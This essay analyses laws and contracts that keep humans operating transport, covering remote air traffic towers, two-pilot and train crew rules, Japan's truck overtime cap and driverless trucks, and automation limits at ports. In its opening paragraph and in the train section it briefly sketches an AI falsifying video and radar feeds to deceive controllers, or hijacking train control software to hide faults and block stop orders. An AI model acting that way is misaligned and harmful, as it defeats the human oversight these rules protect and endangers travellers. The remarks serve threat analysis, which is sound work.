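Moving controllers from fifteen towers to one building in Bodø matters more for protection against AI than for ordinary safety. A controller in a tower can look out of the window if the instruments seem wrong, but one in Bodø sees only what the network delivers. Anyone who could alter the video and radar together could therefore deceive the person whose judgment the rule is meant to preserve. It is also easier to disable one building or coerce its staff than to do the same to fifteen towers with a few people each.

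Labor shortages do not explain where remote towers have spread. Sweden and Norway adopted them mainly to keep remote airports affordable, although recruiting staff there was also difficult. The United States has been slower to adopt them, despite its large and well-documented shortage of controllers. Leesburg, Virginia, used a remote tower on trial for several years, but the FAA never approved the system for permanent use, and the service ended in 2023. American controllers are also scarcest at large, busy facilities, where one person can't look after several airports.

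### AI in the control room

Controllers already use software that predicts conflicts between aircraft, suggests an order for arrivals and warns of an occupied runway, but they still decide what to do and give the instructions. Europe's first rules written specifically for AI in aviation are still a proposal. EASA published it in November 2025, closed the public consultation in March 2026 and had not yet responded to the comments as of September, according to *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026). The proposal covers AI that assists people or cooperates with them. A second proposal will adapt the standards to particular fields.

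In June 2026 EASA also extended its guidance paper to what it calls advanced automation, and acknowledged that some future operations may have no human user present. The paper does not authorize removing controllers, but it treats their presence as a question to settle with safety evidence, as the agency did with the second pilot. As in Japan, a legislator who wanted to keep controllers for a reason other than safety would have to write that reason into the law.

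### Why the cockpit rule held

Remote towers moved the controller to another site, while reduced-crew flight would remove a pilot. A regulator comparing a tower with a remote center has to decide whether cameras show as much as windows, and can test this by running the two side by side with a controller still in the tower. To approve flying with one pilot during cruise, it would have to establish that machines can do everything the second pilot does, including things nobody has listed. The consequences of failure also differ. If the video link to Røst breaks, the airport stops accepting flights and aircraft go elsewhere, whereas an airliner over the ocean has to keep flying after a failure.

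A remote tower also needs approval from fewer governments than a flight with one pilot in cruise. Norway could approve a remote tower at one of its own airports almost by itself. An airline flying with one pilot in cruise would need consent from its own regulator and from the countries it flies over. Cathay, for instance, would have needed China's support. Any of those governments could block the plan, and none would gain much by approving it first.

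Pilots are well organized, and their argument is easy for passengers to understand. Unions for cabin crew, ground staff, engineers and controllers now support their campaign, Safety Starts with 2, according to ITF's *Aviation workers unite to keep two pilots on every flight*. Controllers' unions had less reason to fight remote towers at small airports, because most affected staff could be offered work at the center and some airports might otherwise have lost their service.

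The two-pilot rule has also never faced a severe test. Airlines found enough pilots by paying more, and no manufacturer has yet shown that its equipment can do the second pilot's job. In the earlier model, this is the case where no machine is available at any price, so employers lose little by obeying the rule. EASA has promised to reconsider the rule once the technology is proven. The American controller shortage is a harder test of a government's resolve, and the FAA responded by cutting flights and keeping human controllers.

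## Trains: crew-size rules, driver-only operation and driverless lines

Trains are easier to automate than airliners because the track steers them and a train in trouble can usually stop. Railways have therefore taken staff off trains in stages. Many have removed the guard or conductor and kept the driver. A few lines have replaced the driver with an attendant who has less training, and others run with no staff aboard.

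The industry describes how much of the driving a computer does by grades of automation (GoA). Japan has added a half-step.

| Grade | What the computer does | Who can stop the train from on board |
|---|---|---|
| GoA 1 | Brakes if the driver goes too fast or passes a red signal | Driver |
| GoA 2 | Drives between stations | Driver, who watches from the cab |
| GoA 2.5 (Japan) | Drives between stations | Attendant without a driver's license, in the front cab |
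| GoA 3 | Drives and watches for obstacles | Attendant, who may be anywhere on the train |
| GoA 4 | Runs the whole service | Passengers at most, by pulling an alarm |

The scale doesn't depend on whether there is a second crew member, so a freight train can be GoA 1 with either one or two people aboard. The long American dispute over crew size is about whether to require that second person.

### The American two-person rule

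American train crews shrank from about five people in the 1960s to two in the 1990s, according to the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit in *Florida East Coast Railway LLC v. Federal Railroad Administration* (2026). The engineer drives, and the conductor looks after the cars, talks to dispatchers and deals with breakdowns. Until 2024 no federal regulation set a minimum crew size, though union contracts and some state laws did.

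Regulators took up crew size after July 2013, when a parked oil train rolled away and exploded in Lac-Mégantic, Quebec, killing 47 people. The train had a one-person crew. In March 2016 the Federal Railroad Administration (FRA) proposed a minimum of two people. In May 2019, during Donald Trump's first term, it withdrew the proposal because its accident data did not show that one-person crews were less safe, and it tried to stop states from requiring two. A federal appeals court struck down the withdrawal in 2021. In the court's view, the agency had proposed a two-person minimum and then in effect adopted a one-person rule without following its usual procedures, according to FreightWaves' *US Circuit Court rejects FRA's actions on train crew size*.

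Under President Biden, the FRA proposed the rule again in 2022 and adopted it in April 2024. Six railroads and two trade associations sued. After Trump returned to office, government lawyers defended the rule, even though he had ordered agencies to identify ten regulations to eliminate for each new one. On August 11, 2026, the Eleventh Circuit upheld the rule by two votes to one, and it remains in force.

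### How a railroad gets permission to use one person

The regulation requires at least two crew members on each train, according to eCFR's *Train Crew Size Safety Requirements* (2024). The second person may ride outside the locomotive cab if the two can talk to each other directly. Some passenger and tourist trains are exempt, as are trains that creep through a mine's loading equipment at 10 miles an hour or less and trains worked by remote control. Other freight railroads that want a crew of one have to take one of these routes:

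| Railroad and train | What the railroad must do |
|---|---|
| Small or regional railroad that had used one-person crews for at least two years when the rule took effect | Notify the FRA and adopt safety procedures |
| Small or regional railroad starting one-person trains without the most dangerous cargoes | The same, before the first train runs |
| Small or regional railroad starting one-person trains with those cargoes, or any large railroad | Submit a risk assessment and wait for approval |

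In all three cases the locomotive needs an alerter, a device that sounds an alarm and then brakes the train if the engineer touches nothing for a while. An earlier rule required alerters only on locomotives that ran above 25 miles an hour, according to FreightWaves' *Federal court upholds challenge to FRA’s two-person rail crew rule*. Below 20 miles an hour, an alerter waits about two minutes before its first alarm, and in that time a train at 15 miles an hour covers half a mile.

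To approve a petition, the Federal Railroad Administration (FRA) must find that the one-person train would be at least as safe as a two-person train, and it normally has 120 days to decide. First Coast Railroad, a short line in Florida and Georgia, applied on May 8, 2025, to run one-person trains on two stretches of track. The FRA did not announce the request until April 14, 2026, in *Petitions for Special Approval of One-Person Train Crew Operations* (2026), and gave the public 30 days to comment, half the period that the Eleventh Circuit's opinion describes. A small freight railroad needs approval for one-person trains only if they carry the more dangerous cargoes, so First Coast presumably wants to carry such cargoes on these trains.

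The Federal Railroad Administration published a similar request from Georgia Central Railway in the same issue of the Federal Register. Under both plans, the conductor would leave the locomotive and follow the train in a road vehicle, according to *Serious concerns raised as two short lines petition* by SMART-TD, the main conductors' union. The union asks how far behind the conductor may fall, what happens in heavy traffic, and how an inspector could check. The Transportation Trades Department, AFL-CIO, a federation of 39 unions, opposes First Coast's petition in *FRA Should Reject First Coast Railroad's Petition for One Person Train Crew* (2026).

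Railroads that favor putting conductors in trucks argue that a conductor who drives can reach a broken-down car faster than one who has to walk along the train. If one conductor could cover several trains, the arrangement would also save labor in the same way Norway's remote control towers do.

### Does a second person make trains safer?

The FRA has never had statistics that settle this. It admitted this in 2016, and in 2024 it still could not estimate the rule's benefits in dollars. One-person trains are rare in the United States, and the agency's accident form recorded how many people were on a train but not how many were in the cab. In 2016 federal accident investigators recommended that the agency start collecting the number in the cab.

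The accident trend that the FRA did cite is weak evidence. Its *Train Crew Size Safety Requirements* (2024) reported that accidents caused by human error rose from 0.95 to 1.34 per million train miles between 2013 and 2022. But almost all of those trains had two people aboard, so one-person crews cannot explain much of the increase. Judge Elizabeth Branch, who dissented from the August ruling, objected that the agency had shown no connection between these accidents and crew size.

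The accidents that prompted the rule don't establish whether larger crews are safer either. Canadian investigators could not conclude that the one-person crew contributed to the Lac-Mégantic disaster. Later in 2013, an oil train hit a derailed grain train at Casselton, North Dakota, even though one train had a crew of two and the other a crew of three. Crew members did help keep the fire from spreading.

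The FRA's case is stronger on what people do once a train has stopped. A second person can set hand brakes along the train while the engineer stays at the controls, or uncouple cars at a blocked crossing to let an ambulance through. The FRA also listed eight safety tasks that conductors perform and automatic braking systems do not. Railroad workers gave evidence too. One former engineer described a small child on the track who did not react to the horn or bell. The conductor ran out onto the nose of the locomotive to warn the child, who survived.

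Railroads point out that European freight trains normally have only a driver. Those trains are rarely longer than about 740 meters, while some American trains approach three miles, so a lone American engineer would have to walk much farther to reach a fault. The comparison is fairer for short-line railroads, whose trains are usually shorter and slower.

The two judges in the majority held that Congress had told the FRA to put safety first and that the agency could act before it had better data from accidents. On the second point, they quoted an earlier opinion by Brett Kavanaugh, now on the Supreme Court, that an agency "need not suffer the flood before building the levee." They did not decide that two-person crews are safer.

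The rule also costs little for now. The FRA estimated its cost at $6.6 million over ten years, mostly for paperwork, and counted no wages because the large railroads already use two people on their main lines. Branch thought it unreasonable to leave wages out, since the rule's purpose is to stop railroads from cutting crews later. The agency's 2016 proposal had included the cost of preventing future one-person trains. The current estimate therefore reflects the rule's cost before railroads are ready to cut crews, when a mandate is easiest to keep.

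Labor shortages played little part in the dispute. Large American railroads did run short of crews in 2021 and 2022, but they had cut their workforce by almost 30 percent over the previous six years. They recovered by rehiring and by agreeing to a 24 percent pay rise over five years.

### A rule with allies and a rule without

The same administration that defended the crew rule is trying to repeal a certification requirement for workers who repair signals. In May 2024 the Federal Railroad Administration (FRA) required railroads to certify these workers by checking their training, knowledge and safety record, and to withdraw the certificate after serious violations. In May 2026 the FRA proposed to repeal the whole program. It estimated that certification would cost $9.4 million over ten years and bring $2.9 million in benefits, but the benefits estimate left out some items, such as avoided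 environmental damage.

Railroads had complained that slow approval of their certification programs could delay hiring and training new signal staff. Repealing the certification rule would make these jobs easier to fill without automating them. In March 2025, more than a year before it formally proposed repeal, the FRA announced that it would not enforce the rule's deadlines. It has also stopped reviewing the programs that railroads submit. Progressive Railroading's *Legislators ask FRA not to rescind dispatch, signaling certification requirements* shows that the certification of train dispatchers is also in doubt.

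Politics probably explains the difference in treatment better than safety evidence, which is thin for both rules. The crew rule protects a job on nearly every freight train, and more than 98 percent of the roughly 13,500 public comments on it supported it. In May 2026 a House committee voted 54 to 11 to amend a large transportation bill to include the Railway Safety Act, which would write two-person crews into law. Trump had endorsed the measure that week while seeking union support for Republicans in the midterm elections, according to Bloomberg Law's *Trump-Backed Rail Safety Bid Cleared by GOP-Led House Panel* (2026). BLET, the locomotive engineers' union, notes that Vice President Vance sponsored an earlier version as a senator.

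That act responded to the 2023 derailment at East Palestine, Ohio. The train had three people aboard and derailed because a wheel bearing overheated, which supports the Association of American Railroads' (2026) complaint that many of the new mandates have little to do with the causes of the accident.

Congress has not yet enacted the measure. In July, Shelley Moore Capito, the Republican chair of the Senate Environment and Public Works Committee, leaned against attaching it to a short-term extension (Ogozalek and Marquette, 2026, *Capito throws cold water on adding rail safety language*). Congress then extended the existing transportation law to December 11 (Jeans-Gail, 2026, *Capitol Hill Passenger Rail News Roundup*). *Bury the BUILD Act and start over in 2027* (Davis, 2026) treats the long-term bill as a matter for next year.

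Until Congress passes a law, the two-person minimum depends on the FRA. The court upheld the rule by giving the agency wide discretion, and a later administration that explained its reasons could use that discretion to repeal it. BLET thanked Trump for the victory and asked Congress for a statute that specifies a certified engineer and a certified conductor.

### Japan: from two people to an attendant

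Japanese railways have run "one-man" trains, with a driver and no conductor, on rural lines since the 1970s. JR East, the country's largest passenger railway, is now extending the practice to long commuter trains in Tokyo. It started with the six-car trains of the Nambu Line and the ten-car local trains of the Joban Line in March 2025, and plans to add the eleven-car Yamanote loop by around 2030. Screens in the cab show the driver the platform and doors. The company says its main reason is the shrinking workforce.

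In March 2024, JR Kyushu began running computer-driven trains on the Kashii Line in Fukuoka with an attendant who has no driver's license. The attendant sits in the front cab of the two-car train, watches the track and can stop the train. Japan has had trains with no staff aboard since 1981, when Kobe opened its Port Liner, but they ran on separate tracks that people could not easily enter, whereas the Kashii Line has level crossings. In 2022, a transport ministry panel had set out how such a line could run without a licensed driver if someone stayed at the front to watch for danger.

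Replacing drivers with attendants reduces training more than it reduces staff numbers. A line running 50 trains for 18 hours a day would need about 375 people for two-person crews, or about 190 for drivers working alone, assuming about five workers per round-the-clock post. Using attendants instead of drivers would still take about 190 people, but the railway could train them faster and recruit from a larger pool.

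JR East's plan for the Shinkansen, its high-speed network, would remove the driver and keep other crew:

| Planned date | Section | Staffing |
|---|---|---|
| Fiscal 2028 | Nagaoka to Niigata | Computer drives, driver watches |
| Fiscal 2029 | Niigata station to its depot, empty trains only | Nobody aboard |
| Mid-2030s | Tokyo to Niigata, passenger trains | No driver, but a crew member aboard |

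The company cites the falling population and also expects steadier service and more freedom to add trains when demand rises. High-speed lines suit automation because they have no level crossings and fences keep people out.

Small railways need drivers before they can get this equipment. Fukui Railway, on the Sea of Japan coast, cut services in 2023 because it lacked drivers. The government has also tried to increase the supply of workers by lowering the minimum age for a train driver's license from 20 to 18 in 2024 and opening some railway jobs to foreign recruits.

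### Britain: contracts decide who closes the doors

British law does not require a guard on ordinary passenger trains, so where one is required, the rule comes mostly from union agreements. Driver-only operation, which was meant to save money, began between Bedford and London in 1983, after a dispute that left new trains idle for about a year. By the mid-2010s roughly a third of services ran this way. In 2011 a government-commissioned review by Roy McNulty recommended driver-only operation as the normal arrangement, as one way to cut the railway's costs.

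The fiercest dispute began in 2016 at Southern, a commuter operator south of London. Southern gave drivers control of the doors and turned guards into "on-board supervisors", and trains could run without one. Guards went on strike, and that summer the company cut 341 trains a day, blaming a shortage of crew. Drivers also took industrial action, then settled in late 2017 for a large pay rise and a promise that trains would carry a second person except in defined circumstances. The safety regulator had found that driver-only operation could be safe with suitable equipment, procedures and training.

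Unions won more elsewhere. After long strikes, Northern and Merseyrail agreed to keep a second person on their trains. In late 2022 employers made driver-only operation a condition of a national pay offer, but the RMT union rejected the offer, and the deal its members accepted a year later did not include the condition. These agreements lasted because guards could stop the service immediately by striking, while the savings from driver-only operation would have come slowly.

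Removing guards also does not ease a shortage of drivers. In August 2022 Avanti West Coast sharply cut its London–Manchester timetable after drivers stopped volunteering to work on their days off.

### Germany: one driver, and not enough of them

Many German regional trains already have only the driver responsible for operating them, so there is no second post to cut. Employers have often needed about half a year to fill a driver's job, and several regional operators have run reduced timetables for months because of vacancies. Many drivers are nearing retirement, but working conditions also contribute to the shortage. In 2024 Deutsche Bahn, the state railway, agreed to let drivers and other shift workers cut their week from 38 hours to 35 by 2029. If every driver chose the shorter week, the company would need almost 9 percent more drivers for the same work.

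German railways have mostly responded to the driver shortage by canceling trains and recruiting career changers, whom they can train in about a year. Hamburg has introduced computer-driven suburban trains, but a driver stays in the cab. Nuremberg has run subway trains without drivers since 2008, on a closed system that is far easier to automate than a main line.

Railways need signalers as well as drivers, and the absence of a handful of signalers can disrupt as much service as a strike by hundreds of drivers. In August 2013, illness and vacations left the signal box at Mainz short of staff, and many trains could not serve the city's main station for weeks.

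### Who can still stop the train?

Either the engineer or the conductor can stop a conventional train even if its computer malfunctions, by opening an emergency valve that releases air from the brake pipe and applies the brakes. An attendant at GoA 2.5 can also see an obstacle ahead. At GoA 3, the attendant may be helping a passenger several cars back and would probably learn of an obstacle only after the train had braked or hit it.

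When nobody is aboard a train, people elsewhere control it. Staff can cut the electricity to a subway line, but this would not stop a diesel locomotive or the Kashii Line's battery-powered trains. The mining company Rio Tinto has run driverless ore trains in Western Australia since 2018, with controllers in Perth, about 1,500 kilometers away. A Federal Register notice describes a proposed American trial on 160 miles of track in Georgia, where each pair of battery-powered vehicles would carry a container and take instructions from hand-held controls or a dispatch center. As with Norway's remote towers, an AI that had taken over the software between the controllers and the trains could hide a problem from the controllers. It could also block their order to stop a train.

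Being able to stop one train also gives workers less power than being able to withhold the service. When Paris transit workers struck in December 2019, most metro lines closed or ran only a few trains, but the driverless lines 1 and 14 kept running because drivers could not shut them down by striking. Controllers and maintenance crews could still have halted those lines, but there are fewer of them than drivers, and a maintenance strike takes longer to disrupt service.

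## Trucks: Japan's driver-hours limit and the move to driverless freight

A truck usually has a crew of one, so a company can reduce the crew only by removing the driver. Japan's government is preparing for driverless trucks, citing a shortage of drivers. It worsened that shortage in April 2024 by limiting drivers' overtime to protect their health.

### The overtime cap

A 2018 law capped overtime in most of the Japanese economy but gave trucking until April 1, 2024, to comply. Truck drivers may now work up to 960 hours of overtime a year, while the usual limit elsewhere is 720. Limits on duty time, which includes breaks, also tightened, according to the White Logistics Movement, a government campaign for better conditions in trucking. The maximum duty time that a company and its workers could agree on fell from 3,516 hours a year to 3,400.

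Before the cap took effect, about 30 percent of trucking companies in an industry survey had drivers who exceeded 960 hours of overtime, according to Asia News Network's *New overtime restrictions loom over Japan’s logistics industry*. In long-distance haulage, the share was about half. The cap therefore affected expressway driving most, which is also the easiest part of the job to automate.

Many drivers did not welcome the cap, because they relied on overtime to pay their bills. One told Reuters, in a story carried by Taipei Times (2023), that it would push people out of the trade. Pay figures in MLIT's *総合物流施策大綱（2026年度～2030年度）* (2026), the transport ministry's logistics plan, help explain the worry. In 2024 drivers of large trucks earned ¥4.92 million for 2,484 hours of work, while the average employee earned ¥5.27 million for 2,052 hours. Drivers' hourly pay was therefore about 23 percent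 below average. Only 10 percent of workers in the trade are under 30, compared with 17 percent in the whole economy.

### Forecasts and results

In 2023 a government panel forecast that, if nobody adapted, trucks would be unable to carry about 14 percent of freight, or 400 million tons, in fiscal 2024 and about 34 percent, or 940 million tons, in 2030. Newspapers called the expected shortfall the "2024 problem."

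The driver-hours limit did not cause a general breakdown in deliveries. The Japan Times (2024) reported late deliveries of fruit and vegetables and airports struggling to get enough fuel. JILS's *物流2024年問題の影響と現状に係る実態調査* (2025), a survey by a logistics association, found that about half of the logistics companies surveyed had routes between regions that had become harder or impossible to serve. But most manufacturers and distributors said their goods were still getting through. The survey had only 189 respondents, all subscribers to the association's newsletter.

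The ministry says that Japan largely overcame the 14 percent gap, and credits cooperation between government and business. Trucks did run fuller, using 41 percent of their capacity in fiscal 2024, up from 38 percent five years earlier. But a footnote in the plan gives another cause, a fall in freight carried by commercial trucks from 2.84 billion tons in 2019 to 2.51 billion in 2024. The drop of 330 million tons is about four-fifths of the predicted shortfall. Some of the drop may be cargo that shippers gave up on sending, but the manufacturers' answers suggest that most of it came from weaker demand.

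The cap also reduced working hours less than readers of the forecast might have expected, with large-truck drivers' average hours falling only 2 percent between 2020 and 2024. *物流2024年問題の現状と課題* (小島, 2026) cites a trucking association survey in which about 30 percent of companies admitted breaking at least one of the new duty-time standards, most often because they ran long routes.

The ministry has since lowered its forecast for 2030. MLIT's *2030年度に想定される輸送力不足への対応方針* gives three cases:

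| Assumption about freight in 2030 | Freight to move (billion tons) | Truck capacity (billion tons) | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falls slightly, as the ministry expects on average | 2.43 | 2.26 | 7% |
| Stays at the 2024 level, with a sharper loss of drivers and hours | 2.51 | 2.13 | 15% |
| Returns to the 2019 level, with the same sharper loss | 2.84 | 2.13 | 25% |

Japan could close the smallest of these gaps, 7 percent, without driverless trucks. Drivers spend about 750 hours a year waiting at warehouses and handling cargo, close to a third of their working time. The ministry calculates that cutting this to 625 hours would add 7.5 percentage points of capacity and that fuller trucks would add another 6.6, together about twice the gap. These targets may be optimistic, since Japan badly missed an earlier one for fuller trucks. The ministry also wants drivers' hours to fall to the national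 average by 2030, which would require about 20 percent more drivers to work the same total hours.

The government has tried to make the job more attractive as well. Laws passed in 2025 will forbid freight rates below a government-set cost and discourage long chains of subcontractors, so that more of the money reaches the company that employs the driver. Japan has also opened truck driving to more foreign workers, and in April 2024 it raised the expressway speed limit for large trucks from 80 to 90 kilometers an hour.

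### A supervisor in place of a driver

Engineers classify automated driving by level. At Level 2, the software steers and brakes, but a driver must watch the road throughout. At Level 4, the vehicle drives itself under defined conditions, such as on a particular expressway, and must bring itself to a safe stop if something goes wrong.

Japan has allowed Level 4 services on public roads since April 1, 2023. The operator must submit a plan to the prefecture's public safety commission and obtain a permit, as Jiji Press' *自動運転「レベル4」解禁 自家用車は対象外* (2023) explains. It must also have someone supervise the vehicle. The supervisor may work remotely and does not need to be a qualified driver. The draft rules described by The Legal 500 required supervisors to be able to see, hear and use the monitoring equipment, but did not expressly require a driver's license.

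This is still a human-operation mandate, though a weak one, because the ministry wants one person to monitor several trucks. If each supervisor watched ten trucks, ten people would do the work of 100 drivers at night. Like the controllers in Norway's remote towers, they would rely entirely on information sent over the network.

### Trials in 2026

Since March 2025, the ministry has given self-driving trucks priority in one lane in each direction on about 100 kilometers of the Shin-Tomei Expressway, which links Tokyo and Nagoya. The priority applies on weeknights from 10 p.m. to 5 a.m., and ordinary vehicles may still use the lanes (The Japan Times, 2025).

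The trucks in the main 2026 trials still had drivers. In February the software company TIER IV, the truck maker Mitsubishi Fuso and the delivery company Yamato ran a semi-trailer carrying customers' parcels on two round trips between Tokyo and Osaka. The truck drove itself for about 100 of the 500 kilometers while a driver watched, EVMagz reported. A consortium led by Toyota Tsusho tested another Level 2 semi-trailer that winter. In June a Level 2 truck run by the startup T2 passed through expressway toll gates without the driver steering, according to Washinmura's *T2 Achieves Japan's First Automated Toll Gate Passage by Autonomous Truck* (2026). T2 plans for people to drive its trucks on city streets and hand over to the software at depots beside the expressway.

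Three years after Japan legalized driverless services, the technology and its cost were holding back driverless trucks more than the law was. The ministry hopes to see Level 4 trucks on expressways as soon as possible and has set a target of 1,000 autonomous trucks by fiscal 2030. The World Economic Forum's *How an automated highway could help Japan's logistics industry* (2024) projects that Japan will have about 520,000 truck drivers that year, down from 980,000 in 1995. Even if every autonomous truck ran day and night and replaced five drivers, 1,000 trucks would do the work of about 1 percent of those drivers.

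### The Tokyo–Osaka freight corridor

The ministry's larger project, the "Autoflow Road," would use unmanned electric vehicles to carry pallets between Tokyo and Osaka on their own track, in the median of expressways or underneath them. The ministry aims to open a first section by the mid-2030s. It planned trials at a test track and Narita airport for October to December 2026 (MLIT, 2026), and wants to test the system by fiscal 2027 on a stretch of the Shin-Tomei expressway that is still under construction.

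MLIT's *The Vision of Autoflow Road* estimates that the corridor would cover 8 to 22 percent of the future shortfall. That would be 75 to 207 million tons a year under the old forecast of a 940-million-ton shortfall. The ministry's new average forecast for the entire 2030 shortfall is only 170 million tons. The corridor will open too late to help in 2030, so the case for it depends on the larger shortages the ministry expects in 2040 and 2050.

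Legislators could require companies to put drivers back in ordinary trucks, but not in pallet carriers that have no cab. People could still keep control of the corridor by loading its freight, repairing it or running its power supply. Those jobs would employ far fewer people than trucking does, and a mandate protecting them would be easiest to write before the ministry settles the design.

### Did the cap lead to driverless trucks?

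The dates only partly support the idea that Japan turned to driverless trucks because protecting its drivers had left it short of them. Parliament passed the Level 4 law in April 2022, before the panel had published its forecast, and the government mainly expected the law to help bus services in depopulated areas. METI describes the first such service, in the small town of Eiheiji. Japan had also been testing truck platoons, in which a person drives the first truck and the others follow by electronic link.

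The shortage became officials' main argument for the priority lanes and the freight corridor. According to a ministry overview of logistics policy, the prime minister acknowledged in March 2025 that the feared breakdown had not happened, but told ministers to pursue automated driving and other fundamental innovations because a 34 percent gap was still forecast for 2030. The forecast gap has since shrunk, but the projects have continued.

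The ministry also sees the wages saved by having fewer drivers as a way to pay for automation. In its plan's example, Japan has 200,000 fewer truck, bus and taxi drivers by 2050. If automation kept the same services running, companies would save about ¥1 trillion a year in wages, which they could invest.

### China

China has moved faster than Japan on driverless trucks, although it does not have the same shortage of drivers. According to MLIT's plan, Level 4 trucks already operate commercially in China and the United States. Chinese drivers have complained for years that too many trucks compete for too little freight, so lower costs and industrial ambition explain China's interest better than a driver shortage does.

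Chinese officials have also been more cautious about public roads than the country's reputation suggests. In December 2023 the transport ministry issued guidelines under which autonomous freight trucks should in principle have a driver or safety operator aboard. The guidelines allow exceptions, so they are a weaker mandate than a law, and the national government could drop them without a public fight. Companies have made more progress in mines, where driverless fleets work away from traffic, and with platoons that keep a driver in the first truck.

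### The American fight over an empty cab

The US Department of Transportation interprets its safety rules as not requiring a human driver in an automated truck, and Texas and several other states allow driverless trucks. In May 2025 the company Aurora began hauling freight between Dallas and Houston with nobody in the cab. Within weeks it put an observer back in the driver's seat because the truck's manufacturer asked it to.

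California used to ban autonomous vehicles weighing more than 10,000 pounds from its roads. The Teamsters, the main truck drivers' union, wanted a law requiring a trained person in these vehicles even if the ban ended. The legislature passed such bills in 2023 and 2024, the first by 36 votes to 2 in the state senate, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed both. He argued in 2023 that the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) already had enough power to regulate the trucks.

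The DMV used that power on April 28, 2026, when it adopted rules that allow companies to test and deploy heavy autonomous trucks, according to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). Companies must first complete up to 500,000 miles of testing and submit a detailed safety case, according to Transport Topics' *California Clears Way for Heavy-Duty Autonomous Trucks*. Twenty trucks that each drove 100,000 miles a year would cover 500,000 miles in three months.

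California sets higher standards than Japan for people who assist driverless trucks remotely. Remote drivers, who can take over the driving, need a special permit, and remote assistants, who only advise the vehicle, need an ordinary license, according to Sidley's *California Finalizes a New Regulatory Regime for Testing and Deploying Autonomous Vehicles* (2026).

The Teamsters' California branch sued on August 5, according to *Teamsters built union on innovation but now they're suing to stop it* (2026), an opinion piece from the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank that opposes the suit. Safety+Health's *New California DMV regs permit large driverless trucks* reported that the union had complained that the DMV was making a major policy decision behind closed doors. Like the railroad engineers' union, the Teamsters would rather rely on a statute than on an agency.

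Even a victory in California might not last, because Congress could override state rules. Three federal bills matter most:

| Bill | Effect on drivers | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| AMERICA DRIVES Act | Would let highly automated trucks cross state lines with no driver aboard or at a remote console | Introduced July 2025 |
| SELF DRIVE Act | Would set national rules for the design and safety of automated vehicles | Under consideration in the House |
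| BUILD America 250 Act | Would set federal rules for automated trucks and require a person aboard for some loads | Approved by a House committee in May 2026 |

The third is the long-term transportation bill that Congress has put off. It could override at least some state and local rules, according to Sidley's *The BUILD America 250 Act*. The committee that voted to require two people on freight trains was willing to let most trucks run with nobody on board. Unions represent nearly all freight train crews but only a small minority of long-distance truckers, which probably helps explain the difference.

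The bill's one human-operation mandate would require a person aboard any automated commercial vehicle carrying children or hazardous materials that need warning placards, according to CCJ's *Bill establishing federal rules for driverless trucks*. Gasoline tankers normally carry such placards, as do many shipments of industrial chemicals. The mandate is meant for safety, but it would also keep people in a part of the supply chain that many industries depend on. It would require far fewer drivers than a rule covering all trucks.

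The U.S. administration favors wider use of automated trucks. In October 2026 the Department of Transportation set out a path from limited to broader deployments, as described in *USDOT maps the road ahead for autonomous trucks* (Garner-Bunch, 2026).

### Is America short of drivers?

Representative Vince Fong, who introduced the AMERICA DRIVES Act, presents it partly as an answer to the driver shortage. The American Trucking Associations, which represents trucking companies, estimated in 2021 that the United States was short 80,000 drivers and could be short 160,000 by 2030. FreightWaves' *Fong bill* contrasts the claimed shortage with companies' inability to keep the drivers they hire.

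Turnover at large companies that haul full truckloads over long distances has often been around 90 percent a year. At that rate, a company with 1,000 drivers has to hire about 900 a year to stay the same size. Many of those who leave join a competitor, so the share of drivers leaving the trade is lower, and companies can be constantly recruiting even when the country has enough licensed drivers.

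Companies that combine small shipments from several customers lose only about 10 to 15 percent of their drivers a year. Their drivers need the same basic license but generally earn more and get home more often. If there were simply too few Americans willing to drive trucks, these companies should have trouble too.

In a 2019 article in the *Monthly Labor Review*, a government journal, the economists Stephen Burks and Kristen Monaco found that the market for drivers worked much like other labor markets, and that higher pay should attract more drivers over time. They found high turnover mainly in long-distance truckload work, which employed between a sixth and a quarter of heavy-truck drivers. Some companies struggle to fill jobs at the pay and conditions they offer, but that is not evidence of a demographic shortage.

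Trucking companies would want driverless trucks even if they had plenty of applicants for driving jobs. U.S. federal rules limit a driver to 11 hours at the wheel before a 10-hour break. An automated truck could stop only for fuel, inspections and loading, so it could cover roughly twice the distance in a day, and the company wouldn't have to pay a driver.

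## Container terminals: union contracts against automated cranes

Few of America's long-distance truckers belong to a union, but nearly all the dockworkers who load containers onto their trucks do. On the East and Gulf Coasts, the dockworkers' contract bans fully automated terminals until September 30, 2030. It specifies which machines require a human operator in more detail than most laws do.

### How a terminal works

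When a container ship docks, workers release the rods and locks that hold the containers in place. A quay crane lifts each container ashore, and a vehicle carries it to the yard, where another crane stacks it. Days later, the yard crane retrieves it from the stack and lowers it onto a truck, and a clerk at the gate checks that the driver has the right container. Exports follow the same steps in reverse.

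| Step | Conventional terminal | Automated terminal | East and Gulf Coast contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Securing containers on the ship (lashing) | Dockworkers with steel rods | Still done by hand | No conflict |
| Lifting on and off the ship | Driver in the crane | Operator in an office, with software doing part of each lift | Remote control banned |
| Moving between quay and yard | Driver | Driverless vehicle | Banned if "devoid of human interaction" |
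| Stacking in the yard | Driver in the crane | Software, with an operator helping to load trucks | Remote control allowed, with an operator in control |
| Gate | Clerk | Cameras read the container numbers | Clerk must check every truck live |

Yard cranes are the easiest to automate because they work in a fenced area on fixed ground, while quay cranes serve ships that shift with wind and tide. In 2021 the International Transport Forum, an intergovernmental body linked to the OECD, counted 53 terminals with some automation, which together had about 4 percent of world capacity. None had fully automated its quay cranes, according to HANSA's *Case for port automation not entirely convincing* (2021). Lashing, which secures containers to the ship, is even harder to automate because workers have to climb around the ship and handle heavy rods in narrow gaps.

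### What the East and Gulf Coast contract requires

The International Longshoremen's Association (ILA) represents dockworkers from Maine to Texas. Its *Master Contract* is with the United States Maritime Alliance (USMX), a group of shipping lines, terminal operators and port associations. The contract forbids fully automated terminals and container-handling equipment, and defines "fully automated" as "devoid of human interaction."

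That definition dates from the 2018 contract, FreightWaves reported, and the two sides have long disagreed about it. In JOC's *ILA-USMX contract talks break off over automation* (2017), the union's president, Harold Daggett, complained that employers would call a terminal semi-automated if it had more than two or three people. He wanted a seat for a dockworker beside every computer.

Taken literally, the ban is weak, because even one person checking a machine's work counts as interaction. In 2024 the union protested against an automated gate in Mobile, Alabama, that had been in use since 2008. FreightWaves' *Does the ILA have a point in objecting to automation?* explains that union members there checked the gate's work by hand, so it probably counted as semi-automated. The union apparently hadn't objected to the gate for 16 years, which suggests that such a ban is also hard to enforce.

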